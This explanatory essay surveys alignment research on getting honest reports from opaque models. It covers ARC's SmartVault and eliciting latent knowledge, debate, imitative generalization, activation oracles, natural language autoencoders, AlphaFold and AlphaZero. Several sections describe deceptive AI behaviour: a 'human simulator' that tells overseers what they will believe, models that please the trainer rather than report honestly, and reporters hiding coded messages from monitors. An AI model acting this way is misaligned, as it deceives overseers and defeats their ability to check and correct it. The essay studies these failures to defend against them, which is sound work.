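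A game with only five kinds of object has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible theories, so the system keeps 20 candidates and improves them by changing one rule at a time. To test a theory, it runs the theory's program 20 times from each recorded situation and counts how often the program reproduces what happened. To use advice, it uses a language model to estimate how likely a player who believed the theory would be to write that advice. After each game, the language model turns the system's best theory into advice for the next player.

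Without advice, the system solved all ten games within ten lives, and the median human participant solved nine. A standard deep learning system that learned by trial and error solved no levels within ten lives. A language model playing alone solved at most one level in three of the games and none in the other seven. Colas and colleagues also tested advice on 120 people, who each played five games. Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the system. Advice written by the system helped people about as much as advice from other people.

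Knowledge also accumulated across chains of ten artificial players with only two lives each. Later players did better than the first in the eight games that the first had not already mastered. But 11% of the human messages contained errors. After a false warning about harmless green blocks, one person and the system both avoided the blocks for three episodes.

These results show that a readable world model can be better than an opaque one when experience is scarce. Deep learning often needs millions of steps, so it had little chance to learn in ten lives, and we can't tell from this comparison which approach would do better with far more data. The games were also unusually favourable to readable theories. The researchers wrote both the games and the theories in the same language, so a short, correct program always existed, and the system received a list of objects and events instead of raw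 pixels. People gained little from advice in games that mainly required quick reactions, which fits Barnes's concern that some knowledge is hard to put into words. Colas and colleagues think that applying the approach to the real world will require advances in automatic programming, statistical inference and hardware.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would report probabilities and have no goals of its own. Its most relevant feature for the SmartVault is that it would consider many theories together. Suppose two theories fit all the video equally well, and people's prior judgments give 70% to the one with a real diamond and 30% to the one with a replica. A search for the single best description would keep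 only the first, whereas a system that averages over both would report a 30% chance that the diamond is gone. Christiano also wanted $z$ to express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for an unknown quantity. Either way, the theories must describe the diamond in terms people understand.

### Designing instead of searching

Alex Flint thinks the problem is relying on search at all. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes machine learning as defining a large set of possible programs and a test, then searching for a program that does well on the test. Flint compares this to a chopstick factory in which one department produces sticks of random shapes and another sends back only a score. Engineers instead design airplanes, microwaves and ballpoint pens, and can explain why they should work. Flint argues that a test based on a system's outputs can't distinguish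 an honest explanation from one that only sounds plausible, so people have to look inside the system to see how it produces its answers.

Christiano agreed that design's success outside AI was a reason for hope, but said that search was badly outperforming design in AI. He thought design might do better once AI systems did the designing and could use large amounts of computing power. In the meantime, he preferred to prepare for a future in which search remained dominant.

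One reader suggested that understandable models might sometimes perform almost as well as opaque ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, combined a learned network with a look-ahead method its engineers had designed. MuZero also learned its own model of the game, but did only somewhat better. If using understandable models reduces performance so little in other areas, developers might accept the loss.

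Another reader raised a harder problem. Even if engineers understand every part of a new AI, what it later learns from reading a book was not in their design and may be as opaque as anything gradient descent produces. Flint agreed that even a well-designed system would probably use search to find explanations of its observations. Design could make the learning procedure understandable, but the world model might still need something like imitative generalization.

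### Judging a whole library at once

People can use a long description to answer a question by reading only the parts relevant to that question. But to judge the description's prior, they need the probability that everything in it is true, which they can't get by judging each sentence separately.

Irving's *Learning the smooth prior* illustrates the difficulty using several sentences that all say, in slightly different words, that huskies are large, fluffy dogs similar to wolves. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is also about 90%, because they are almost certain to be true or false together. Adding the unrelated sentence that tomatoes are usually red, also with a 90% chance, lowers the figure to about 81%. Someone who treated 1,000 versions of the husky sentence as independent would calculate the chance that all of them are true as 0.9<sup>1,000</sup>,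 or about 1 in 10<sup>46</sup>.

Sorting the sentences into unrelated groups would help, but there may be no clear boundaries between groups. A language network can produce a long chain of sentences that begins with huskies and ends with tomatoes, with each sentence slightly different from the one before. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment that produced such chains. In one, "i can't do it" came directly before "i can do it", and a description that asserted both would have a probability of zero.

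Rohin Shah suggested settling the matter by debate. One debater says that $z$ has a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>, the product of 10<sup>−13</sup> for the first half and 10<sup>−17</sup> for the second half given the first. The other says that the second figure should be 10<sup>−11</sup>. They keep dividing the disputed part until they disagree about one sentence. Irving objected that the probability of that sentence still depends on everything else in $z$. The judge can look at only a few other sentences, so Shah's method seemed to assume that the probability of the whole follows from the probabilities of small groups of sentences.

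*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that that assumption is not always true. Suppose three claims say that the roll is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Each has a probability of one half, any two are both true a quarter of the time, and all three are true a quarter of the time. If the last claim is changed to "2 or 3", the probabilities for each claim and each pair stay the same, but all three claims can never be true together. A dishonest debater who cited only the probabilities of the pairs could therefore make an impossible description look quite likely.

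Irving hoped that an approximate version would be good enough if researchers understood how it failed and left a margin for error. Computers round numbers, for example, but a well-designed method keeps the resulting error within a known limit, even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

The search also needs people to judge only how much more probable one description is than another, which Christiano suggested might be easier than judging each one's probability separately. If two libraries differ in one sentence, people can ignore whatever that sentence does not affect. This makes the task much smaller, but a sentence about how metal expands could still affect thousands of others.

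A good reason to try to judge the whole description is that separate debates can miss contradictions. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics, in which government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it does not. A model might produce a recommendation for stimulus in one debate and for a higher minimum wage in another, and neither judge would see the contradiction. Because a single $z$ has to support both answers, a proper estimate of its probability would expose the conflict. Evan Hubinger proposed a less demanding remedy, which is to let debaters question a copy of their opponent that has not yet seen the current question.

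### When the best model has no diamond

People might be able to read a description and judge its prior without learning what happened to the diamond. *My research methodology* describes an AI that models the world as atoms. It predicts people and machines by simulating their atoms, and it can easily read the camera's recordings off the simulated computer. A description that lets people predict the video must include all the facts about atoms. It can leave out which arrangements of atoms are diamonds, because including that would not improve the prediction.

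Suppose someone adds the correct definition of a diamond to a description, and people think the definition has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. The log prior falls by 4.6 and the likelihood stays the same, so the search will rank the description without the definition higher. Adding any other familiar concept that the model does not need also lowers the prior without raising the likelihood.

Christiano noticed that this story contradicts itself, since a computer cannot simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer. But he thought the problem would remain if the model used concepts that were lower-level than ours, or ones that were simpler but alien to us. Christiano, Cotra and Xu's 2021 report calls this "ontology mismatch", meaning that the model divides the world into different things than people do. One could draw a person's understanding of the vault as a network, with nodes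 for the diamond and the robber and arrows showing how they affect each other. The best predictor might have no node for the diamond, and its information about the diamond could be spread over thousands of quantities that also describe the pedestal, the air and the light.

Engineers could require every description to include a definition of "diamond". No definition would change the predicted video, so the choice among them would depend on the human prior. If people understood the model's terms, this choice would be like the one between the dog rule and the snow rule, and they would probably choose well. If they did not, a definition that meant "whatever makes the camera show a diamond" might look as good to them as the correct one, and it could be much shorter. Overseers would then hear that the diamond was safe whenever the video looked right, as they would from a model that had learned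 to report what people believe.

Ontology mismatch may be less common than the atom story suggests. *Interoperable high level structures* discusses quantities called natural latents. A natural latent accounts for nearly all of the connection between a set of smaller facts, and you can estimate it well from any one of them. The material of a stone is an example. Chips from different parts of a diamond have the same hardness and bend light in the same way, but once you know that the stone is diamond, testing one chip tells you almost nothing more about the next. Any one chip is also enough to identify the material. Where natural latents exist, different minds will find approximately matching versions of them, according to a mathematical result. An alien model would then probably have something that corresponds to "diamond", even if it had no single node for it.

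Someone would still have to decide which smaller facts to examine and what to call the result. This is fairly easy when describing what a stone is made of, but harder with a word like "stolen", because a stolen diamond can have exactly the same atoms as one its owner has lent to a friend.

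## The case for training the model to report what it knows

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wrote the SmartVault report, would keep the opaque predictor and train a translator for it. ARC calls this task eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge is whatever the predictor represents but does not show in its video.

The predictor first works out what is going on in the vault and then turns the result into video. Engineers would attach a second output, the reporter, to the first stage. The reporter would answer questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues want the combined system to run about as fast as the original and predict about as well. They also require that it never give an answer that it clearly knows is worse than another. They have no formal definition of "knows", so they judge each case separately.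 For example, a predictor knows about a swap if its forecast is accurate because some part of its computation tracks the swap.

### Two reporters with the same score

People can't label the hard cases reliably, so the obvious approach is to train the reporter on easy ones. A weak AI operates the vault, using plans that people can follow, and any tampering it attempts is easy to spot. People label what happened, and engineers train the reporter to match the labels. The engineers hope the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI takes over the vault.

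Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The table gives their answers to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

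| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes |

Only the first two cases can appear in training with reliable labels. Both reporters answer correctly in those cases, so gradient descent on the labels does not favor either reporter. If engineers ended up with the human simulator, a search for plans would again select the plan that best fooled people.

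Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 100,000 cases and get 50 wrong. The human simulator reproduces their mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator matches only 99,950. Christiano and colleagues would therefore penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and have an AI critic point out ways the person could be wrong. This could remove the human simulator's advantage without giving the direct translator one.

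### Asking what will please the trainer

Christiano described a more general form of the problem in 2020. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say, and people ask it whether she is happy. They can't check the answer, but they can require it to be plausible and to fit the model's other answers. An honest policy would put the model's representation of Alice's thoughts into words. Another policy would give the answer that the person training the model will like best, which a model that predicts people well can already work out.

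*Introduction to inaccessible information* explains why pleasing the trainer may be a simpler policy than reporting honestly. An honest model needs extra machinery to translate its internal information, whereas a model that pleases the trainer only has to change the question it answers. Training that favours short descriptions would therefore favour pleasing the trainer. The truth may also sound less convincing than a false explanation. Suppose Bob refuses ice cream every third day, and today is both a third day and a cold one. People may prefer the explanation that he dislikes ice cream in cold weather, even though the real reason is that it is a third day.

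A weak model gains little from this policy because it does not understand its trainer well. Christiano expected the policy to score at least as well as honest reporting by the time models reached human level. Experiments on small models could therefore find honest reporting without showing that it would last in more capable ones.

One reader objected that pleasing people should take more computation, since the model has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. Another replied that an honest model also has to decide which facts to mention, how precisely to state them, and which caveats to add. I think the objection is stronger for yes-or-no questions, where an honest model has little to decide. But a human simulator may not need to work out the truth, because it can start from the predicted video.

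### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a possible predictor and a bad reporter that would do just as well in training as a good one. The builder must either argue that this scenario is implausible or propose something new.

In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault and label what happened. Suppose a person could discover 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of three flaws at random will include that one only 3% of the time, so a reporter that imitates the observer will often disagree with the operator's label, while the direct translator should agree with it more often.

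The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer who checks for all 100 flaws. Its answers match the labels because it accounts for anything the operator could have thought of. It fails only when a plan uses facts that no person knows, and a superhuman system might find such plans. The builder could give the operator AI assistants, but gradient descent may still learn things more efficiently than people and their assistants can. The builder could also use imitative generalization to improve the operator's understanding, but the best description of the world might not include the concept of a diamond.

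Better labels do not solve the problem, so the builder next proposes penalising complexity in the reporter. This might favour the direct translator, which only needs to locate human concepts in the predictor, whereas a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason.

The breaker answers that the human simulator stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while the translation may get longer. Suppose the human simulator takes 10 gigabytes to describe. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the translation might take 1 gigabyte, and training would favor it because it is shorter. If the predictor represents the world as quantum fields, the translation might have to pass through atoms, molecules and solid objects and take 50 gigabytes, and training would favor the human simulator.

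A penalty on computation time is more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so the direct translator can reuse that work, while the human simulator has to infer what happened from the video. This advantage might grow as predictors grow. But a translator for a predictor with 10<sup>13</sup> internal quantities may need to read many of them, and the training questions may be easy enough for the human simulator to answer quickly. Harder questions do not always help, because both reporters could fail on something like an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

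*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters for using the later stages of the predictor's computation. A theft happens before the video that conceals it, so an honest reporter should be able to answer early. In the paper's counterexample, a robber first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will then steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been altered, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. The penalty may therefore favour a reporter that says what people will believe over one that says whether the diamond is safe.

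Finally, the builder could compare answers across different cases. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but a mistake makes the tampering visible in one of them. A reporter that reports tampering only in that case looks suspicious. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to pass these checks too, for example by following a policy of pleasing the trainer. Christiano and colleagues admit that this reply is far from conclusive, because keeping false answers consistent across many randomly chosen cases might take more computation than telling the truth.

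### What the 2022 prizes added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Most proposals explored ideas the center had already considered, but some contained new approaches or counterexamples.

A common proposal was to reward the reporter for helping a second AI, usually to guess the predictor's activations, which are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. A direct translator's answers tell the second AI whether the predictor has represented a real diamond or a perfect fake, whereas a human simulator gives the same answer for both.

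However, the reporter could hide a code in its answers by varying its wording, or by answering questions that nobody can check in whatever way carries the most information. Twenty yes-or-no answers to such questions could carry any of about a million messages. Even if engineers removed variations in wording and required the answers to agree with one another, the reporter might still encode a message by choosing among many consistent but false accounts of the world. The Alignment Research Center regarded this as a more pessimistic assumption than its earlier ones, and gave prizes to proposals that would fail only under this assumption.

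Another proposal was to penalise large changes in the answers when the world changes only slightly. For example, thieves might commit ten robberies, raising a screen with a false picture in front of the camera, faster each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Engineers can penalise this switch only if they know which situations are similar, and they may not be able to work that out from the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state even though the new sentence describes a very different world.

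Engineers could also begin with a simple predictor, for which honest translation is easy, and update its reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. Many machine learning researchers have a similar hope, that a model trained to be honest early will stay honest. The center's counterexample uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. A predictor can forecast the grid cell by cell or by following moving patterns called gliders. If a predictor that works with cells begins to use gliders for 1% of its forecast, the reporter needs a new dictionary for that 1%, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier than learning the dictionary.

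Some entrants suggested using debate to produce better labels. The center replied that its human simulator already represents what people would conclude after long AI assistance. It conceded that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to find, or might answer every question correctly, but nobody had shown any of this.

These are also worst-case arguments, so they show only that the methods lack a guarantee. In 2021 Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method with such a guarantee exists.

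### What a reporter would give amplification and debate

A working reporter could settle disputes in which a debater has little to cite except the predictor's output, like the one about whether unusual vibrations would loosen the diamond's case. The judge could ask the reporter whether the case will come loose and use the answer as the last step of the debate. In amplification, an assistant could ask the same question at the bottom of a tree of subquestions and pass the answer up.

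The reporter only has to translate what the predictor represents into terms the judge can understand. It does not have to explain why the predictor's weights are good, because gradient descent has already done the search that Christiano thinks cannot be divided among assistants, and the predictor's record supports its forecasts. But the judge would have to trust the reporter based on how engineers trained it, since checking its answer separately would bring back the original problem.

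The reporter also does not have to explain how a trick works. If it reports that the diamond will be missing, the overseer can reject the plan without understanding the rest of it. Christiano and colleagues focus on such plain questions and call the task "narrow" elicitation. They mainly want to know whether things look normal for the normal reason. For example, if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, people assume he remembered it. If a tiny machine has replaced part of his brain and produced the word, the reporter must not say he learned it at school, but it may say that the cause is beyond human understanding.

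A reporter that guides a search has to be extremely reliable. Suppose it recognises each of the ten tampering plans with 99% probability, and its errors are independent. It then has about a 10% chance of missing at least one. If it misses one, the search will choose that plan, because that plan still has the best video. Raising the reporter's accuracy to 99.99% would reduce the chance of a miss to about 0.1%.

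Even a perfect reporter of this kind would miss some dangers. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement and, five years later, devotes their life to making paperclips. No single step looks wrong to a person, so narrow questions would not expose the manipulation. The researchers suggest comparing this person with the many versions of them who might have watched other advertisements, nearly all of whom would think it a bad idea to devote their life to paperclips. They have not worked out the details of this comparison.

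### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The center now works mainly on a different way to use what is inside a model. In 2025 it set a goal of estimating a network's behaviour from its weights at least as well as people can by running the network on random inputs. It wants to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the model never does so in testing.

Understanding a model's structure can make this far cheaper. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three independent events all occur, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore

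$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Just running the model and counting catastrophes would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but someone who knew about the three events could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

A smaller example shows how an estimate can go wrong. A circuit takes three random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the first two are both 1 and the last two are both 1. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being both 1, so multiplying the two chances gives an estimate of 1/16 for the circuit outputting 1. The correct answer is 1/8, because the pairs share the middle bit. A short piece of advice, "the middle bit appears in both pairs", is enough to correct the estimate.

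The center's matching sampling principle proposes that advice like this is always available. For any type of network there should be an estimator, and for any particular network an explanation no longer than roughly the list of its weights. Given the time it takes to run the network $k$ times, the estimator's average squared error should be at most

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(M(x))}{k}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the network's output on a random input, and the variance measures how much the output varies between inputs. Averaging $k$ random runs gives the same error. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it may not assume that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. The center has no exact definition of this condition.

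The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports success for simple layered networks with random weights. The method starts with statistics of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together. It then approximates the statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated the probability of very rare outputs to within 30%, when sampling with a similar amount of computation would probably never have produced one.

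A network with random weights has learned nothing, so this result does not yet help with the SmartVault. Training creates patterns that the method ignores. The center hopes to record these patterns as they form and give them to the estimator as advice, because it might be impossible to recover them from the finished network's weights.

People might not be able to read these explanations either. The Alignment Research Center expects some to be as large and incomprehensible as the networks, and intends them as input to an algorithm. This is a big change from amplification and debate, where a person checks the last step, because people would instead check the algorithm's design and accept its results.

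For the SmartVault, the algorithm would need to explain why the camera usually shows a diamond, which is normally because a diamond is there. It could then flag any plan whose video shows a diamond for some other reason. The Alignment Research Center calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. But its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the center has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

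Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gave the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thought it very likely that every pattern in a computation has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern.

### Putting activations into words

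Other researchers have built tools that resemble reporters for language models. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes one kind, which the company published in 2025. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. It usually starts as a copy of the model it will study. Engineers put placeholder symbols in its prompt, add the activations at those positions, and train it on three kinds of task:

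- It answers questions about how the other model will tend to behave, for example after an instruction to act like a pirate.
- It answers yes-or-no questions about a text from the activations that the text produced, such as whether the text is positive.
- It predicts the words that came before or after the point where engineers took the activations.

Anthropic then applied oracles to models with secrets. One model gave hints about a word it had learned never to reveal, and the researchers asked the oracle what the word was.

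This is much like training a reporter on easy questions. The labels for the last task come from the text itself, which removes human error, but they cover only things that somebody can check. Anthropic also warns that an oracle may do its own reasoning. A model might represent several clues that a user is Irish without representing that conclusion, and an oracle could combine the clues and report "Irish". *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation may also contain a concept that the oracle fails to report.

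Natural language autoencoders do not need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a paragraph of English, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the paragraph alone. Training reduces the average error

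$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the English text replaces the compressed code in an ordinary autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it. Both models first train on summaries of the text that produced each activation. The verbaliser then generates descriptions, and training reinforces those that lead to better reconstructions. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery, the pair starts at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

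The descriptions can capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the edit, most often ending in "mouse" or "house".

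This is close to the prize proposal in which a reporter helps a second AI guess the predictor's activations, so it could have the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code in the wording.

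It is weaker evidence against a code made of false statements, because translation preserves them. The descriptions contain many false statements. One named a particular Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that chronicle. Removing false claims related to the subject hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated false claims, so some false details carry information. I don't think this shows deliberate coding, since a wrong detail can be a clumsy way to convey the right topic, but it does show that training can reward a description that is useful but false.

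*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from a system Chalnev developed independently. The system's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers were better at sorting the same activations into categories. Chalnev concluded that this mostly showed the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good.

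Both kinds of tool are also easier to build because the model they study already writes English, so engineers can copy it to make the verbaliser or the oracle. The SmartVault's predictor produces video, so a separate language model would have to learn to read its activations, and people would have to find training examples in which they already knew what the predictor represented.

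## Can what a model has learned be explained at an affordable cost?

A reporter would let overseers use what a model knows without explaining why the model is right. Debate and imitative generalization, however, require people to be able to explain what the model has learned, or at least the part in dispute, with roughly the resources used to train the model. Christiano's objection assumes that for some valuable models, an explanation would take many times the resources that the predictions do.

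The answer depends on the ratio of explanation cost to training cost, and especially on whether that ratio rises as models get larger. Suppose that explaining a $1 million model costs another $1 million, and that explanation cost grows as the 1.5th power of training cost. Explaining a $100 million model would then cost $1 billion, which would support Christiano. If the two costs grew in proportion, explaining the larger model would cost $100 million, which many developers could afford. The defenders' case would be stronger still if the explanations revealed facts that nobody had known to look for. Nobody appears to have measured how the ratio changes with model size, so the evidence is indirect.

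In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more work than finding and running the model. This is harder to believe because an explanation can be longer than the model it explains. In the Game of Life, for example, the rules take up perhaps 200 bits, but explaining one regularity in the grid might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. However, the pattern has a large effect only if it often appears by chance, so a search that does as much work as the simulation should also find it. Christiano found the conjecture plausible but had neither a strong argument that it always holds nor a compelling counterexample.

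Christiano expects that explanations people can understand are significantly harder to find than the ones in this conjecture, which only an algorithm has to read. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that a limited search budget requires deciding which parts of a model's behaviour are worth explaining, which "seems extremely hard". The Alignment Research Center hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. It considers doubling the computation a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, but this is more than the slight increase it sought in its 2021 report.

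### Protein folding

Christiano and colleagues used protein folding as their example of something that may be much easier to predict than to explain. The history of AlphaFold gives some idea of whether they were right.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences in other organisms. In 2020 it was far more accurate than earlier systems in a contest to predict shapes that experimenters had not yet made public. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that the network does not derive a protein's shape from a compact theory of folding.

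AlphaFold gives two kinds of confidence score. The first, from 0 to 100, estimates how well each amino acid's distances to its neighbours will match those in an experimental structure. A score above 90 means very high confidence, while a score below 50 often marks a stretch of the chain with no fixed shape. The second score covers pairs of amino acids. It estimates the error in one amino acid's position, in ten-billionths of a metre, when the predicted and true structures are aligned at the other. If this error is small within each half of a protein but large between the halves, the shape of each half is probably right, but the predicted arrangement of the two halves is unreliable.

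The network learned to produce these scores by comparing its predictions with known structures. The scores therefore reflect how accurate its past predictions were. A biologist can use them to judge how far to trust each part of a predicted structure, but they don't explain why it has that shape.

The confidence scores can also be wrong. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) describes a small protein whose measured structure did not match AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions. It also cites a study of proteins that switch between two shapes, which AlphaFold predicts poorly, apparently because it has memorised structures from its training data. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers altered a protein's sequence in ways that should physically have changed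 its shape, but the predicted shape stayed the same.

Memorisation cannot fully explain AlphaFold's accuracy, because AlphaFold is also accurate for many proteins that have no close structural relative in the main public database, as *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) points out. Its 93 million weights may therefore contain general patterns of folding that no person has written down. Researchers have begun to look for these patterns by altering the weights and observing how the predicted shapes change, but the source of the accuracy "remains largely opaque".

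People who use such models to design new proteins are in a similar position to the SmartVault's owner. They search for sequences that the model rates highly, and some of these fail in the laboratory. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* describes an analysis of 3,766 proteins designed to stick to a chosen target. Physics-based calculations helped researchers pick out the designs that worked, even when they already had the confidence scores. So a partial explanation can be useful well before anyone understands the whole model.

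Biologists know a good deal about why proteins fold. Parts of the chain that repel water tend to end up on the inside, for example, and physicists understand the forces between atoms. But working out a particular protein's shape from these facts takes a great deal of computation. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that simulating the physics was still infeasible for structures of more than 50 amino acids, and a typical protein has several hundred. AlphaFold 2 took weeks to train but predicts a structure in seconds or minutes. The paper proposes that AlphaFold is in this sense a better condensed description of folding than the best physical theories.

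This is the closest thing to direct support for Christiano's view, since an explanation in terms of atoms exists in principle but takes far more computation than the prediction. But a simulation works out the shape from scratch, and describing the patterns that AlphaFold itself uses might take less computation. Nobody has found such a description, but that may only be because little effort has gone into looking. Overseers can also manage without an explanation here, because a laboratory can measure the shape of any protein that matters enough.

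### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can learn what a model knows. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. A reader of the SmartVault report, samsamoa, suggested using AlphaZero to study how to get knowledge out of a model, and asked what should happen when the model's concepts are completely foreign to the user. Familiar concepts are fairly easy to find. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game.

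Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not already have. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They then searched for a pattern of activations that was more strongly present in the better line at every step:

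$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines, and $v$ is the concept, a list of weights on those activations. Minimizing the sum of the weights' absolute values favours concepts that involve few activations.

Most of the candidate concepts were of no use for teaching, because some were already familiar and others applied to only one position. The researchers therefore took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. For each concept, they trained this student on positions that illustrated it and tested the student on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder, because patterns in human games captured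 those concepts about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games did, which left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

The student learned the surviving concepts with little training. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played such positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 more rounds of self-play training. This is good evidence that passing on an idea can take far less work than discovering it, which defenders of debate need to be true. But the student was the same kind of network as its teacher, and it only had to copy the moves.

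Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then studied three or four concepts each. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero would have played, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
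|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the group was small. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. No grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, so the experiment cannot rule out either explanation.

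It is also unclear whether the grandmasters received an explanation, since they saw examples and never a description of the concept. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advances a bishop, which provokes Black into moving a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. Later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange. White is better after this because the pawn has moved, and would be losing if it had not. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what this puzzle has in common with another on the same concept.

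A judge taught by example might have better intuitions about a position but still be unable to divide the idea into claims for two debaters to dispute, just as a person can tell which tower of cards is more stable without being able to say why. Teaching by example could still help amplification and debate by extending what a person can judge directly at the bottom of the tree.

The experiment used concepts chosen because another network could learn them, so it does not show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. Results from a different chess model suggest that the rest may be harder to learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up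 to 85% accuracy, but from the deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may no longer use those concepts, or may store them in a form that is harder to read.

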